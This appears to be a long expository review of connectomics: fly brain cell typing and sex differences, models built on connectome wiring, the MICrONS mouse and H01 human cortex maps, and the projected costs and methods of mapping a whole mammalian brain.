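Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, examined whether the FlyWire map was representative of fruit flies or specific to the one fly it came from. They compared it with the hemibrain, an earlier map from another fly, which Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) described in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. Nearly every hemibrain neuron had a counterpart of similar shape in FlyWire, but about a third of the cell types proposed for the hemibrain could not be reliably identified there.

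Schlegel and colleagues concluded that many of those types had come from dividing one brain's neurons too finely. They proposed a stricter definition, under which a type is a group of cells that each resemble cells in a different brain more than they resemble any other cell in their own brain. For example, two neurons in one brain may have slightly different branches. If a second fly has the same two variants, and each neuron clearly matches one of them, the neurons are two types. If the difference doesn't recur, it is individual variation and the neurons belong to one type. By this standard, they counted 8,453 types in the female brain.

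Most neurons fit into a recurring type. The definition doesn't guarantee this, although it does guarantee some agreement between brains because it counts only what recurs. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a type in at least one earlier map, and had to revise the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. Their paper in *Cell* (2026) lists 11,710 types across the brain and cord, up from 11,691 in the preprint.

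Individual connections are less consistent. Berg and colleagues found 3.74 million connections between cell types in the male and female brains. Most of these are weak and unreliable, although most synapses belong to strong connections that appear reliably in each brain. The team discarded connections below a noise threshold (fewer than 8 synapses in the male or 11 in the female), which left 721,000, about a fifth.

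Some of the remaining variation comes from how the maps were made. The balance of inputs to one group of smell neurons looked different in the male and in FlyWire, which maps a female brain. Berg and colleagues attributed this to differences in microscopy and tracing rather than sex, because the hemibrain, also from a female, agreed with the male.

The male and female brains share 8,069 cell types. Another 138 exist in both sexes but differ in shape, 289 exist only in males and 71 only in females. These are counts of types, though several news reports give them as counts of neurons. The differences are mostly in the higher brain centres, while the neurons that bring in sensory signals and drive muscles are largely the same. A small number of unusual neurons also changes the connections of many ordinary ones. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement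 by one of the laboratories that led the work, puts the neurons with wiring differences at 12% of the male brain and 4% of the female brain. The preprint gave 18% and 8%, so the estimate depends a good deal on how the team separates real differences from noise.

### Why similarity points to the genes

Two flies share most of their genome, but they have different experiences, and chance affects the growth of each brain differently. If a neuron has the same shape and the same strongly connected partners in both flies, the most likely explanation is that the genome directs its growth. Wiring shaped by experience should differ between flies with different experiences, and wiring that arose by chance should differ even between the left and right halves of one brain.

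The two halves of a fly's brain share a genome and a life history, so differences between them give a measure of chance variation. One type of visual neuron appears once on each side of the FlyWire brain. In the male's visual system, Berg and colleagues found it on the left but not on the right. They think its absence was a developmental error, and they estimate that such errors affect fewer than 1% of neurons on each side.

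Similar wiring across flies doesn't prove that genes specify it. Laboratory flies grow up in much the same surroundings, so similar experience could produce some of the similarity. Neurons also fire before the animal has any experience, and this activity could shape the wiring in the same way in every fly. Variation between flies doesn't rule out genetic control either. A genome can fix how many partners a neuron has and leave the choice of partners to chance, as seems to happen in the mushroom body, the smell-learning centre that inspired the hashing algorithm.

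The comparison between the sexes is stronger evidence because it involves a known genetic difference. In the central brain, 89% of the neurons found only in males express *fruitless* or *doublesex*, compared with 6.4% of those that look the same in both sexes. Fly neurons descend from stem cells, each of which produces a recognisable family. Part of the difference between the sexes arises because some members of certain families die during development in females. One family has 349 neurons in the male and 205 in the female. Excluding neurons found in only one sex, the counts are 199 and 201.

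An inherited switch can make the same sound lead to different behaviours in each sex by changing which neurons a shared detector connects to. Neurons called vpoENs respond to courtship song in both sexes and have a similar shape in both. In females, they excite neurons that open the vaginal plate so that the fly can mate. Males lack those neurons, and their vpoENs connect strongly to a type of P1 neuron, a male-only group that promotes courtship and aggression.

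Researchers can also use the maps to check the arithmetic of the genomic bottleneck on a real brain. Naming one of 166,700 neurons takes about 17 bits, so a plain list of the male's 25.6 million neuron-to-neuron connections takes about 440 million bits. The fly's genome, at roughly 180 million letters, can hold only about 360 million. The recurring part of the wiring, the 721,000 reliable connections between cell types, needs only 13 bits per connection, or 9 million bits in all, and would fill less than 3% of the genome. This smaller list omits the strengths of the connections and which individual cells within a type connect, and it covers only the brain.

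### A visual system with the wiring held fixed

Knowing that wiring is inherited doesn't tell us what it computes. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the computation can be worked out from a map. They combined earlier maps of small pieces of the pathways that detect motion. A fly's eye is a hexagonal grid of several hundred small lenses, each with a column of nearly identical circuitry behind it, so they worked out the connections around one typical column and repeated them over a grid of 721 columns. This gave 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1,513,231 connections.

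Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $V_i$, which changes according to

$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + L_i + \sum_j s_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\max(V_j, 0).$$

The sum runs over the neurons $j$ that connect to neuron $i$. $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the map, and $s_{ij}$ is $+1$ if the connection excites and $-1$ if it inhibits. The team took these signs from data on neurotransmitters and receptors. $L_i$ is the light that reaches a light-sensing cell and is zero for other neurons. Training could not change any of these values.

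Training could adjust how quickly a neuron responds ($\tau_i$), its resting voltage ($V_i^{\text{rest}}$) and the strength of a single synapse ($\alpha_{ij}$). All neurons of one type share the first two values, and all connections from one type to another share the third. If a T4 neuron receives ten synapses from one Mi1 neuron and five from another, the first connection is twice as strong. This sharing leaves 734 adjustable numbers, where a model without the map would have had well over a million. Convolutional networks share weights in the same way, but here the anatomy justifies it, at least approximately.

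The team then trained the network on clips from the animated film *Sintel* to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point of a scene. A small second network decoded optic flow from the simulated neurons' activity at a single instant, so the fly circuit had to make the comparisons across time needed to detect motion. Flies go through no equivalent training. The team used the training to estimate physiological values that the microscope cannot measure, assuming that evolution tuned the circuit for a similar task.

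The team used no recordings of neural activity to build the model, so they could test it against recordings from 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 versions from different starting values and focused on the ten that did the task best. Fly visual neurons tend to respond more strongly to either an increase in light (ON) or a decrease (OFF), and experiments had established which for 32 types. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect moving ON edges, that T5 neurons detect moving OFF edges, and that the neurons providing their input are not selective for direction.

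Further experiments separated the effect of the map from that of training. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network still predicted ON and OFF preferences well, but it predicted direction preferences poorly. The chain of excitation and inhibition seems to determine ON and OFF preferences almost by itself, whereas motion detection also depends on timing, which the map lacks. A network trained with only a list of which cell types connect to which also predicted activity poorly. The detailed pattern of connections therefore mattered, and copying only such a list may not be enough.

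### Simulating the whole brain without training

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modeled far more of the brain, using more than 125,000 neurons from FlyWire, but made each neuron much cruder. Each one adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away over time, and fires a brief pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. Every neuron follows the same equation and every synapse has the same strength, so neurons differ only in which others they connect to, how many synapses each connection has, and whether they excite or inhibit. The team did not train the model on any task.

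Researchers tested a simulation of the fly brain by activating chosen sensory neurons. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar or water, the signal reached neurons that respond to those tastes in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. They also activated neurons in the simulated brain's feeding region one type at a time to predict which would make the motor neurons for feeding fire, then checked the predictions by using light to activate the same neurons in living flies. The model also predicted how tastes combine, such as how an unpleasant taste counteracts an attractive one.

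In a simulation of the whole fly brain, stimulating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activated a small set of neurons that make up the circuit for cleaning the antennae.

The model includes very little physiology but still works, which suggests that wiring and signs carry much of the information for these reflexes. However, these reflexes are favourable cases, because the routes from taste or touch to muscle are short and the signal mostly flows one way. The simulated neurons are also silent until stimulated, so the model has no hunger and no background activity for inhibition to reduce. Some real neurons have the same wiring in males and females but fire at different rates, which this model could not reproduce.

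### Reading a function from the wiring

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung used the connections in the fly's visual system to predict what its cells respond to. Hubel and Wiesel had worked in the opposite direction in the cat, recording cells' responses and guessing at the connections. Seung predicted that three Dm3 cell types and three TmY types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and that each cell signals the orientation of whatever lies in its part of the view. Other connections suggest that the circuit can tolerate changes in position and fill in broken outlines. The TmY cells send signals to neurons that project to the central brain, and Seung conjectured that these neurons combine orientations, for example by responding only when two occur together. He presented all of this as predictions for experimenters to test.

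The fly's compass is the clearest example of a computation that one can read from a wiring diagram. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman recorded from a doughnut-shaped region at the centre of the brain while flies walked on a ball. A single patch of the ring was active at a time, and it moved round the ring as the fly turned. The patch still moved with the fly's turns in darkness, so the circuit was adding up the fly's own movements.

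The fly's compass neurons are wired to keep a single patch of activity on a ring and move it as the fly turns. Each neuron collects its input from one wedge of the ring, and the wedges together represent all directions. Nearby neurons excite each other in loops, while widespread inhibition suppresses the rest, so only one active patch survives. Two other sets of neurons receive signals from the active wedge and send them back to the ring slightly displaced, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the fly walks straight, the two sets balance and the patch stays where it is. When the fly turns, one set fires more strongly and pushes the patch in the corresponding direction. Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020) found these loops and displaced connections in electron microscope images and described them in *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring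 Attractor*.

The fly's compass would drift if it only added up turns, so the fly corrects it by sight. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, traced the pathway from the eye to the ring and used its connections to infer which features, from which part of the view, each input neuron carries. Their recordings confirmed some of these inferences. The fly has to learn which scene goes with which direction. Each visual input neuron contacts compass neurons all the way round the ring, and Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, showed that experience soon changes the strengths of these contacts. An engineer could reuse the inherited ring, which can represent any heading, in a robot without copying any one fly's learned strengths.

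### Did the maps reveal anything new?

Most of these successes, however, were in circuits that scientists already understood. Lappalainen and colleagues picked motion detection because it was well studied, and they knew what task to train the model on. In the 1990s, theorists proposed ring circuits like the fly's to explain head-direction cells in rats, and the feeding and grooming circuits were familiar too. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) notes the same pattern in purely mathematical analyses, which "rediscovered" known circuits in the worm and recovered well-studied ones in the fly.

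Some of this confirmation was unavoidable, because a new method has to be tested first where the answers are known. But in several cases the maps revealed something new. Male flies that hear a courtship song, for example, begin to court each other. Earlier experiments suggested that song-sensitive neurons called vPN1 excite the P1 neurons that promote courtship, but vPN1 neurons appear to release an inhibitory neurotransmitter, so they cannot excite P1 directly. Berg and colleagues found the likely answer in the male map, where vPN1 inhibits another male-only type that itself inhibits P1, so vPN1 activity frees P1 from inhibition. Of the types that are specific to one sex or differ between the sexes, the team could not match 188 (37%) to any earlier description. Lappalainen's models also suggest that five further types might respond to moving ON edges. One of these, TmY3, receives no input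 from other neurons known to detect motion, so it might detect motion independently of T4 and T5.

Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male map, thinks the largest change has been in how theorists work. He said they used to ask "How could a brain work?" and now have to explain how this particular wiring produces a known function, as International Business Times Australia reports in *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. This is a gain, but it depends on someone knowing the function. So far, a map has been most useful when researchers already had a behaviour, a recording or a task to go with it.

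So the fly maps have not yet given AI a useful computation that nobody had thought of. Carlos Ribeiro, whose team helped make the male map, told Live Science for *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that the fly's architecture "could suggest principles for designing more efficient artificial systems". Researchers can look for such principles without knowing what each circuit does by putting the wiring into an artificial network and comparing it with shuffled wiring, though results so far are mixed. Seung's approach is another way to look. An experiment on his orientation cells would be a harder test of what a map can reveal than further agreement in the motion pathway, because he made his prediction before anyone had recorded the cells' responses.

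## What do the cubic-millimetre maps of mouse and human cortex contain?

Much of a fly's wiring recurs from one animal to the next, and neurons can often be matched one by one. Comparing animals this way is harder in the mammalian cortex, because it has far more neurons of each type and changes a great deal with learning. By early 2025, nobody had mapped even one complete cortical area with an electron microscope. The two best-known maps each cover a fragment of about a cubic millimetre, one from the visual cortex of a mouse and the other from the temporal lobe of a person with epilepsy.

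### A mouse that watched films

Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has since produced a first draft from one male mouse, which Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

The mouse carried added genes that made its excitatory neurons glow when they were active. In each of 14 sessions, it sat or walked on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched about 84 minutes of video, mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a virtual environment. Through a window in the skull, a microscope recorded the glow of an estimated 75,909 neurons in the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring visual areas.

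When the mouse was 87 days old, the team preserved its brain, cut out the same piece of cortex and sliced it into 27,972 sections about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts for 12 days so they could stop it before it lost several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. The team lined up blood vessels and cell bodies in the two sets of images to match traced neurons to recorded ones. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand, and software has proposed matches for many more.

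The block measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living animal, or 0.93 cubic millimetres. It holds more than 200,000 cells, and software detected 524 million synapses. The data are divided into two parts, and the team separated 84,035 individual neurons in the larger one, which contains about 65% of the slices.

For most of those neurons, only the dendrites are mapped reliably. Software traces dendrites well enough that 99% of the inputs it assigns to a neuron are correct, but it makes many more mistakes with axons because they are thin. By September 2024, proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons (1.7%), and had followed some much further than others. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one axon can take from a day to two weeks or more. The male fly map took about half an hour of proofreading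 per neuron.

Each corrected axon is still informative. Bae and colleagues describe, for example, one pyramidal cell (the main kind of excitatory neuron in the cortex) with 1,412 output synapses. Of these, 662 are on excitatory neurons, 275 on inhibitory neurons and 116 on neurons that the software could not classify. The other 359 are on loose fragments of dendrite.

### Which cells the inhibitory neurons contact

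Inhibitory neurons in the cortex differ in which cells they contact and where. Basket cells form synapses on or near the cell body, where they can strongly affect whether the cell fires. Martinotti cells contact parts of the dendrites farther from the cell body. Some inhibitory neurons mainly contact other inhibitory neurons, so their activity releases excitatory cells from inhibition.

Many inhibitory neurons in the MICrONS data favour particular types of excitatory neuron, even when other types are mixed in among their targets. Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2024) report this in *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, after examining every inhibitory neuron in a column of 1,352 cells that runs through all the layers of the cortex. Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024) note in *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the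 higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* that models often treat inhibition as covering everything nearby, which the MICrONS data contradict.

Different kinds of inhibitory neurons also preferred the same targets. For instance, one kind may contact the cell bodies of a type of excitatory neuron while another contacts the dendrites of the same type. In The Transmitter's *Inhibitory cells work in concert to orchestrate neuronal activity in mouse brain*, Nuno Maçarico da Costa, who led the study, called this shared specificity remarkable. The large output neurons of layer 5 form their nearby synapses mainly on inhibitory cell types that inhibit them in return.

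The column also contained two populations of inhibitory neurons that inhibit other inhibitory neurons. Schneider-Mizell explained in a Bluesky thread that one population targets cells that make the chemical somatostatin, which include Martinotti cells. The other targets basket cells, and its neurons have a distinctive wispy shape. He was also surprised by how many subdivisions the excitatory neurons had. Layers 2 and 3, which researchers often treat as one layer in the mouse's visual cortex, turned out to be distinct.

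These rules are about cell types, so an engineer could write them in a short table. The types may also have a recognisable genetic identity. Bae and colleagues report that one team linked Martinotti cells in the images to classes based on gene activity. The team matched them by cell shape, using other experiments that had measured both shape and gene activity in the same cells.

### Neurons that respond alike

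Excitatory neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex connect more often and more strongly if they respond to similar stimuli. *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex* (Muir, Molina-Luna and colleagues, 2017) already described this like-to-like wiring as established. But most early studies covered small volumes and a single layer, and it was hard to tell how much of the effect came from neurons with similar responses having axons and dendrites in the same places.

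Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. They started with 148 recorded neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 recorded neurons that receive synapses from them. After they removed cells with unreliable or poorly predicted responses, 144 of the first group and 3,920 of the second remained.

They measured how similarly two neurons respond using a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict each neuron's response to any video. They ran the twin on 250 new clips and correlated the two neurons' predicted responses. With recordings from the real mouse, they could have used only the six clips it saw repeatedly. In tests on other mice, the twin's correlations were closer to those from a long recording than correlations from six real clips were. The main analyses gave the same like-to-like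 result when repeated with the real responses.

For each of the neurons with proofread axons, the team compared three groups of possible partners:

- neurons that receive at least one synapse from it
- neurons with a dendrite that passes within 5 micrometres of its axon but receives no synapse
- neurons in the same region whose dendrites never come that close

On average, the connected neurons responded most like the starting neuron, followed by neurons whose dendrites its axon passed without forming a synapse, and then the remaining neurons. This was true within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. So axons tend to run near the dendrites of neurons that respond similarly, and they tend to form synapses with the more similar of the neurons they pass.

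To measure that selectivity, the team modelled the number of synapses per unit of shared path. Suppose the axon of neuron $i$ and the dendrites of neuron $j$ run within 5 micrometres of each other for a total length $L_{ij}$, and $N_{ij}$ is the expected number of synapses between them. Leaving out terms that let the effect differ between pathways, the model is

$$\log \frac{N_{ij}}{L_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_{ij} + u_i,$$

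where $S_{ij}$ is how alike the two neurons are and $u_i$ allows for differences between axons, such as how completely proofreaders traced them. If proximity explained everything, $\beta_1$ would be zero. If $\beta_1$ were 1, for example, a pair whose similarity was higher by 0.2 would have $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times as many synapses for the same shared path. The team found a positive relationship in all four pathways.

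Shared path alone leaves much of the connectivity unexplained. Within the primary visual cortex, an axon and a dendrite formed only about 1.1 synapses per millimetre of shared path, so most of their close approaches did not produce a synapse.

Similar pairs also had slightly larger synapses, which are usually stronger, but similarity explains little of the variation in synapse size. Ding and colleagues give a correlation of 0.032, which would mean that similarity explains about 0.1% of the variation. That figure fits poorly with their p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ for 6,608 pairs, which would need a correlation nearer 0.12. Even then, similarity would explain little more than 1%. Like-to-like wiring is a statistical tendency spread over many synapses, and it can't be used to predict whether one particular neuron connects to another.

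The twin also separates what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons ran further alongside the dendrites of neurons that resembled their own neuron in either respect, but generally only similarity in what the neurons respond to affected synapse formation along the way. In three of the four pathways, neurons that receive signals from the same axon were also more alike than the pairwise rule predicts.

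All of this comes from one mouse, and the statistics treat pairs of neurons in it as independent samples. In a typical fully proofread axon, 43% of the ends inside the block were points where the proofreader could no longer follow it. Some pairs counted as near misses must therefore be connected, which would make the measured effect too small. Within layers 2 and 3 of the primary visual cortex, connected neurons preferred lines at similar angles, as expected, but unlike in earlier work, unconnected neurons were just as similar. The team thinks this is because most neurons in this patch happen to prefer similar angles.

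Ding and colleagues then trained an ordinary recurrent network, in which units feed back to one another, to recognise handwritten digits. The network had 1,000 units and started without like-to-like wiring, but developed it during training, with an effect about as large as the mouse's. Removing like-to-like connections reduced its accuracy more than removing the same number of random connections of equal strength, which suggests the wiring is useful. But engineers have little reason to copy it from a brain, because ordinary training produces it anyway.

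### A piece of human temporal lobe

The human map, H01, comes from tissue that surgeons removed to reach the source of a patient's seizures deeper in the brain. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*.

| | MICrONS | H01 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Visual cortex of one adult mouse | Temporal cortex of one person aged 45 |
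| Size (mm) | 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 | Up to 3 × 2, but 0.15 thick |
| Cells | More than 200,000 | About 57,000 |
| Neurons | 84,035 separated in the larger part | About 16,000 |
| Synapses | 524 million | About 150 million |
| Neurons with recorded activity | About 75,909 | None |
| Proofread | 1,433 axons (September 2024) | 104 cells in the first release |

In H01, glia, the cells that support neurons, outnumber neurons two to one. Dividing synapses by neurons gives about 9,400 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,000 in the larger part of the mouse block. As *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* points out, some of that difference could come from the methods, since the two projects used different kinds of electron microscope and different software.

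A human neuron receives thousands of inputs, and nearly all of them are weak, often a single synapse from a given axon. But Shapson-Coe and colleagues found rare axons that form many synapses on the same cell, up to about 50. An axon that made synapses at random with the cells it passed would be very unlikely to produce such a strong connection.

Nobody knows what these connections are for. In the mouse, pairs of neurons joined by several synapses respond more similarly than pairs joined by one, so the strong human connections might come from learning. They could also form during development, with certain kinds of axon wrapping around certain kinds of cell. Recordings of the H01 neurons' activity would help to decide between these explanations, but there are none.

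The patient had drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons removed the tissue to reach something beneath it, but years of seizures and medication may have changed its wiring, and there is no comparable map of a healthy person's cortex to check against. Removal and preparation also seem to have altered the tissue. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* reports that its blood vessels have collapsed and the ends of the glial cells around them are swollen. The fragment includes all the cortical layers, but it is only 0.15 millimetres thick, so many axons and dendrites are cut off and few neurons are complete. The mouse block is nearly a cube, so it is better for following local circuits.

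### Inherited and learned wiring in the maps

Both maps come from adults. The mouse had been able to see for about ten weeks, and the patient was 45 years old. Some researchers therefore think that a map of the cortex is mostly a record of what one individual learned.

Matching individual neurons between brains worked for the fly but won't work for most of the cortex. Bae and colleagues point out that a fly cell type is often just a few neurons with similar functions, whereas a single mammalian type includes a huge number of cells that respond to different things. A neuron in one mouse's cortex has no obvious counterpart in another's, and only types, layers and statistical tendencies can recur between brains.

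The targeting preferences of inhibitory neurons are the best candidates for inherited rules. They apply to whole cell types, so a genome could encode them through the surface molecules that axons use to recognise their targets. The layers are good candidates for the same reason. It's much harder to see how a genome could make two pyramidal cells connect because they respond to the same pattern, when thousands of cells of the same type surround them. Ding and colleagues suggest that synapses form or survive according to a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

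Inheritance and activity can act on the same connection, however. Inhibitory neurons that make the protein parvalbumin connect densely to the pyramidal cells around them, as a type-based rule would predict. But Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, found that these neurons most strongly inhibit the pyramidal cells that excite them strongly and share their visual preferences. Cell type may determine which neurons connect, while activity adjusts how strongly. Ding and colleagues also leave open how axons reach regions of similar neurons. An axon could follow chemical signals there during development, or it could spread more widely and keep only the branches that end up among similar neurons.

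Mapping a second mouse in the same way would show whether the inhibitory preferences recur. Bae and colleagues (2025) counted only three other public rodent reconstructions at least 5% as large as theirs, and all three covered different brain regions. Smaller experiments have found like-to-like wiring in many mice, but that doesn't settle whether it is inherited, because each mouse could have learned it separately, as each trained copy of the recurrent network would.

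Comparing ages is more informative. Ko and colleagues did this on a small scale in *The emergence of functional microcircuits in visual cortex* (2013). They recorded neurons' responses in living mice, then tested connections between the same cells in tissue slices. When the mice first opened their eyes, their neurons already responded selectively to visual features, but neurons with similar responses were not yet more likely to connect. That preference appeared over the following days and weeks, as connections reorganised.

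Like-to-like wiring doesn't depend entirely on vision. When the same group repeated the experiment in 2014 with mice raised in darkness, similar neurons still connected preferentially, although the relationship was weaker for responses to natural films. Activity that the brain generates by itself may be enough to start this wiring. Those experiments tested small numbers of nearby cells in the upper layers. Block-sized maps of a newborn mouse and of one raised in darkness would extend the comparison to connections between areas and show whether inhibitory neurons connect to specific targets before the animal has seen anything.

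## How soon could a whole mammalian brain be mapped, and at what cost?

Comparing mice of different ages and upbringings requires several maps, so the cost of each map matters as much as whether anyone can finish the first.

A mouse brain takes up about 500 cubic millimetres and contains some 70 million neurons. The MICrONS block is about a five-hundredth of that volume. A human brain is 2,400 times larger than a mouse's, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and contains 86 billion neurons. To follow the thinnest branches, a microscope has to record points no more than a few tens of nanometres apart, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) assume a spacing of 10 nanometres in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. At that spacing, a mouse brain has $5 \times 10^{17}$ points, which produce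 one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of images at two bytes each. A human brain would produce more than 2,000 exabytes.

### Where the money goes

The first cost is preparing the tissue. Technicians stain it with heavy metals to make cell membranes visible, then slice it. Laboratories can reliably stain pieces about a millimetre thick, but a whole mouse brain is much thicker. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), the record of a Harvard-led project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, lists whole-brain staining among the advances needed for a complete mouse map. Mistakes during preparation add to later costs. A millimetre of axon can run through 25,000 slices as thin as those in MICrONS, and losing a few in a row can interrupt the tracing of that axon.

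The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Allowing for downtime, Zanichelli and colleagues credit each machine with 100 to 200 million points per second. At the higher rate, twenty machines would need

$$\frac{5\times10^{17}\ \text{points}}{20 \times 2\times10^{8}\ \text{points/s}} = 1.25\times10^{8}\ \text{s} \approx 4\ \text{years}.$$

At the lower rate they would need eight years. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up, and only a handful of institutions own several.

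Alignment, automatic tracing and proofreading follow imaging. The best-known estimate of the total cost comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, which the British research foundation Wellcome published in 2023. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, it put imaging at $200–300 million, proofreading at $7–21 billion and the total time at up to 17 years. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapted the same estimate and put alignment and automatic tracing at about $800 million. He says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, but these figures give a share of between 86% and 95%.

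Wellcome thought that proofreading a whole mouse brain by hand might take about 100,000 person-years. That is roughly three hours for each of its 70 million neurons, compared with half an hour per neuron for the male fly. Three hours may be too low, since one expert told Zanichelli and colleagues that correcting just the local part of a mouse pyramidal cell's axon takes about 40 hours. If all 8.6 million neurons in the mouse's neocortex (most of its cortex) took that long, the neocortex alone would need more than 170,000 person-years. The cost also depends heavily on wages. The estimate of $7–21 billion implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, whereas outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour would cost about $20,000.

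Better software may already have made this cost breakdown outdated. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the 95% figure but say that recent AI methods bring proofreading down to about the cost of imaging. One such method, PATHFINDER, proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons and uses a second model to score how plausible the resulting shapes are. Its developers reported in a 2025 preprint that it let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. That speedup would cut the $7–21 billion proofreading cost to $83–250 million. Alignment and automatic tracing would then be the largest item, and the whole map would still cost more than $1 billion unless they became cheaper too. Nobody has yet shown that the 84-fold gain carries over to other tissue and other microscopes.

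### Who made the estimates

The lowest cost figures come from people who would do the mapping. Payne heads E11 Bio, a non-profit that is developing a mapping method called PRISM and was looking for partners when he published his roadmap. He predicted that the cost would fall at least 100-fold within five years, and expected that mapping later brains would cost tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps as little as $10 million. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million to map five brains from small mammals, mainly to study their reward circuits. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation that launched E11 Bio.

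| Estimate | Date | Figure | What kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 2023 | $7–21 billion for proofreading a mouse brain, plus imaging and tracing | Projection by a research funder, drawing on experts in the field |
| Payne | December 2024 | At least 100 times cheaper within five years | Projection by a developer of the method |
| Marblestone and Payne | Undated | About $30 million per mouse brain "in the near future" | Projection in a request for funds |
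| Zanichelli and colleagues | September 2025 | $16,500 per neuron for the worm, about $100 for larval zebrafish | Estimates, mostly of past work, by researchers in the field |

All of these figures are estimates, not taken from project accounts. Even the cost per neuron in past projects is a best estimate, adjusted for inflation, that covers everything from sample preparation to proofreading. Measurements of labour are firmer. Proofreading the male fly took 44 person-years, and experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron on the human fragment, H01.

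Estimates of past costs still help in judging the projections. At $100 per neuron, the rate for larval zebrafish, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. Marblestone and Payne's projection of $30 million works out to 43 cents per neuron, although mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. Their figure is an average over five brains, from a $150 million budget that includes $50 million for equipment, so the first brain would cost more.

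### Swollen tissue and protein barcodes

The cheaper estimates assume that light microscopes will replace electron microscopes. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, which is too coarse for tracing axons. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak a slice of brain in a gel, attach its proteins to the gel and loosen the bonds that hold the tissue together. When they add water, the gel swells evenly and carries the proteins with it. After a 16-fold expansion, points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary microscope to distinguish them.

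A method called LICONN uses this degree of expansion and stains all the proteins, so the images show the same dense mass of branches as an electron microscope's. Software from electron microscopy traced the neurons in these images with comparable accuracy. Staining particular proteins also identified excitatory and inhibitory synapses in the same tissue. Imaging about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex took 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years for a whole mouse brain, compared with about 80 for a 91-beam electron microscope at its higher rate. But the light microscope is a standard, relatively cheap model, so a laboratory could buy many.

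PRISM addresses proofreading by giving each neuron a barcode. Viruses carry genes for 18 protein tags into the neurons, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Researchers then expand the tissue about fivefold and stain for the tags in successive rounds. When the software finds two fragments of axon that might belong together, it compares their barcodes. There are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ possible combinations, so if every tag were equally likely to be present or absent, two unrelated neurons would match by chance about once in that many comparisons. A barcode can also reconnect an axon across a damaged slice, where an electron microscope image shows only the axon's shape.

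In a pilot on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour. Scaling this up depends on getting barcodes into nearly every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues note that one of the better viruses injected into the blood reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. The barcode proteins may also spread unevenly along an axon, so its far end can appear to carry a different barcode from the cell body.

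No microscope yet combines the speed and resolution needed either. The ExA-SPIM light microscope imaged entire expanded mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but its images were far too coarse to trace every neuron. Payne relies on similar machines when he predicts that imaging will cost a tenth as much as with electron microscopes.

### Reading connections with a sequencer

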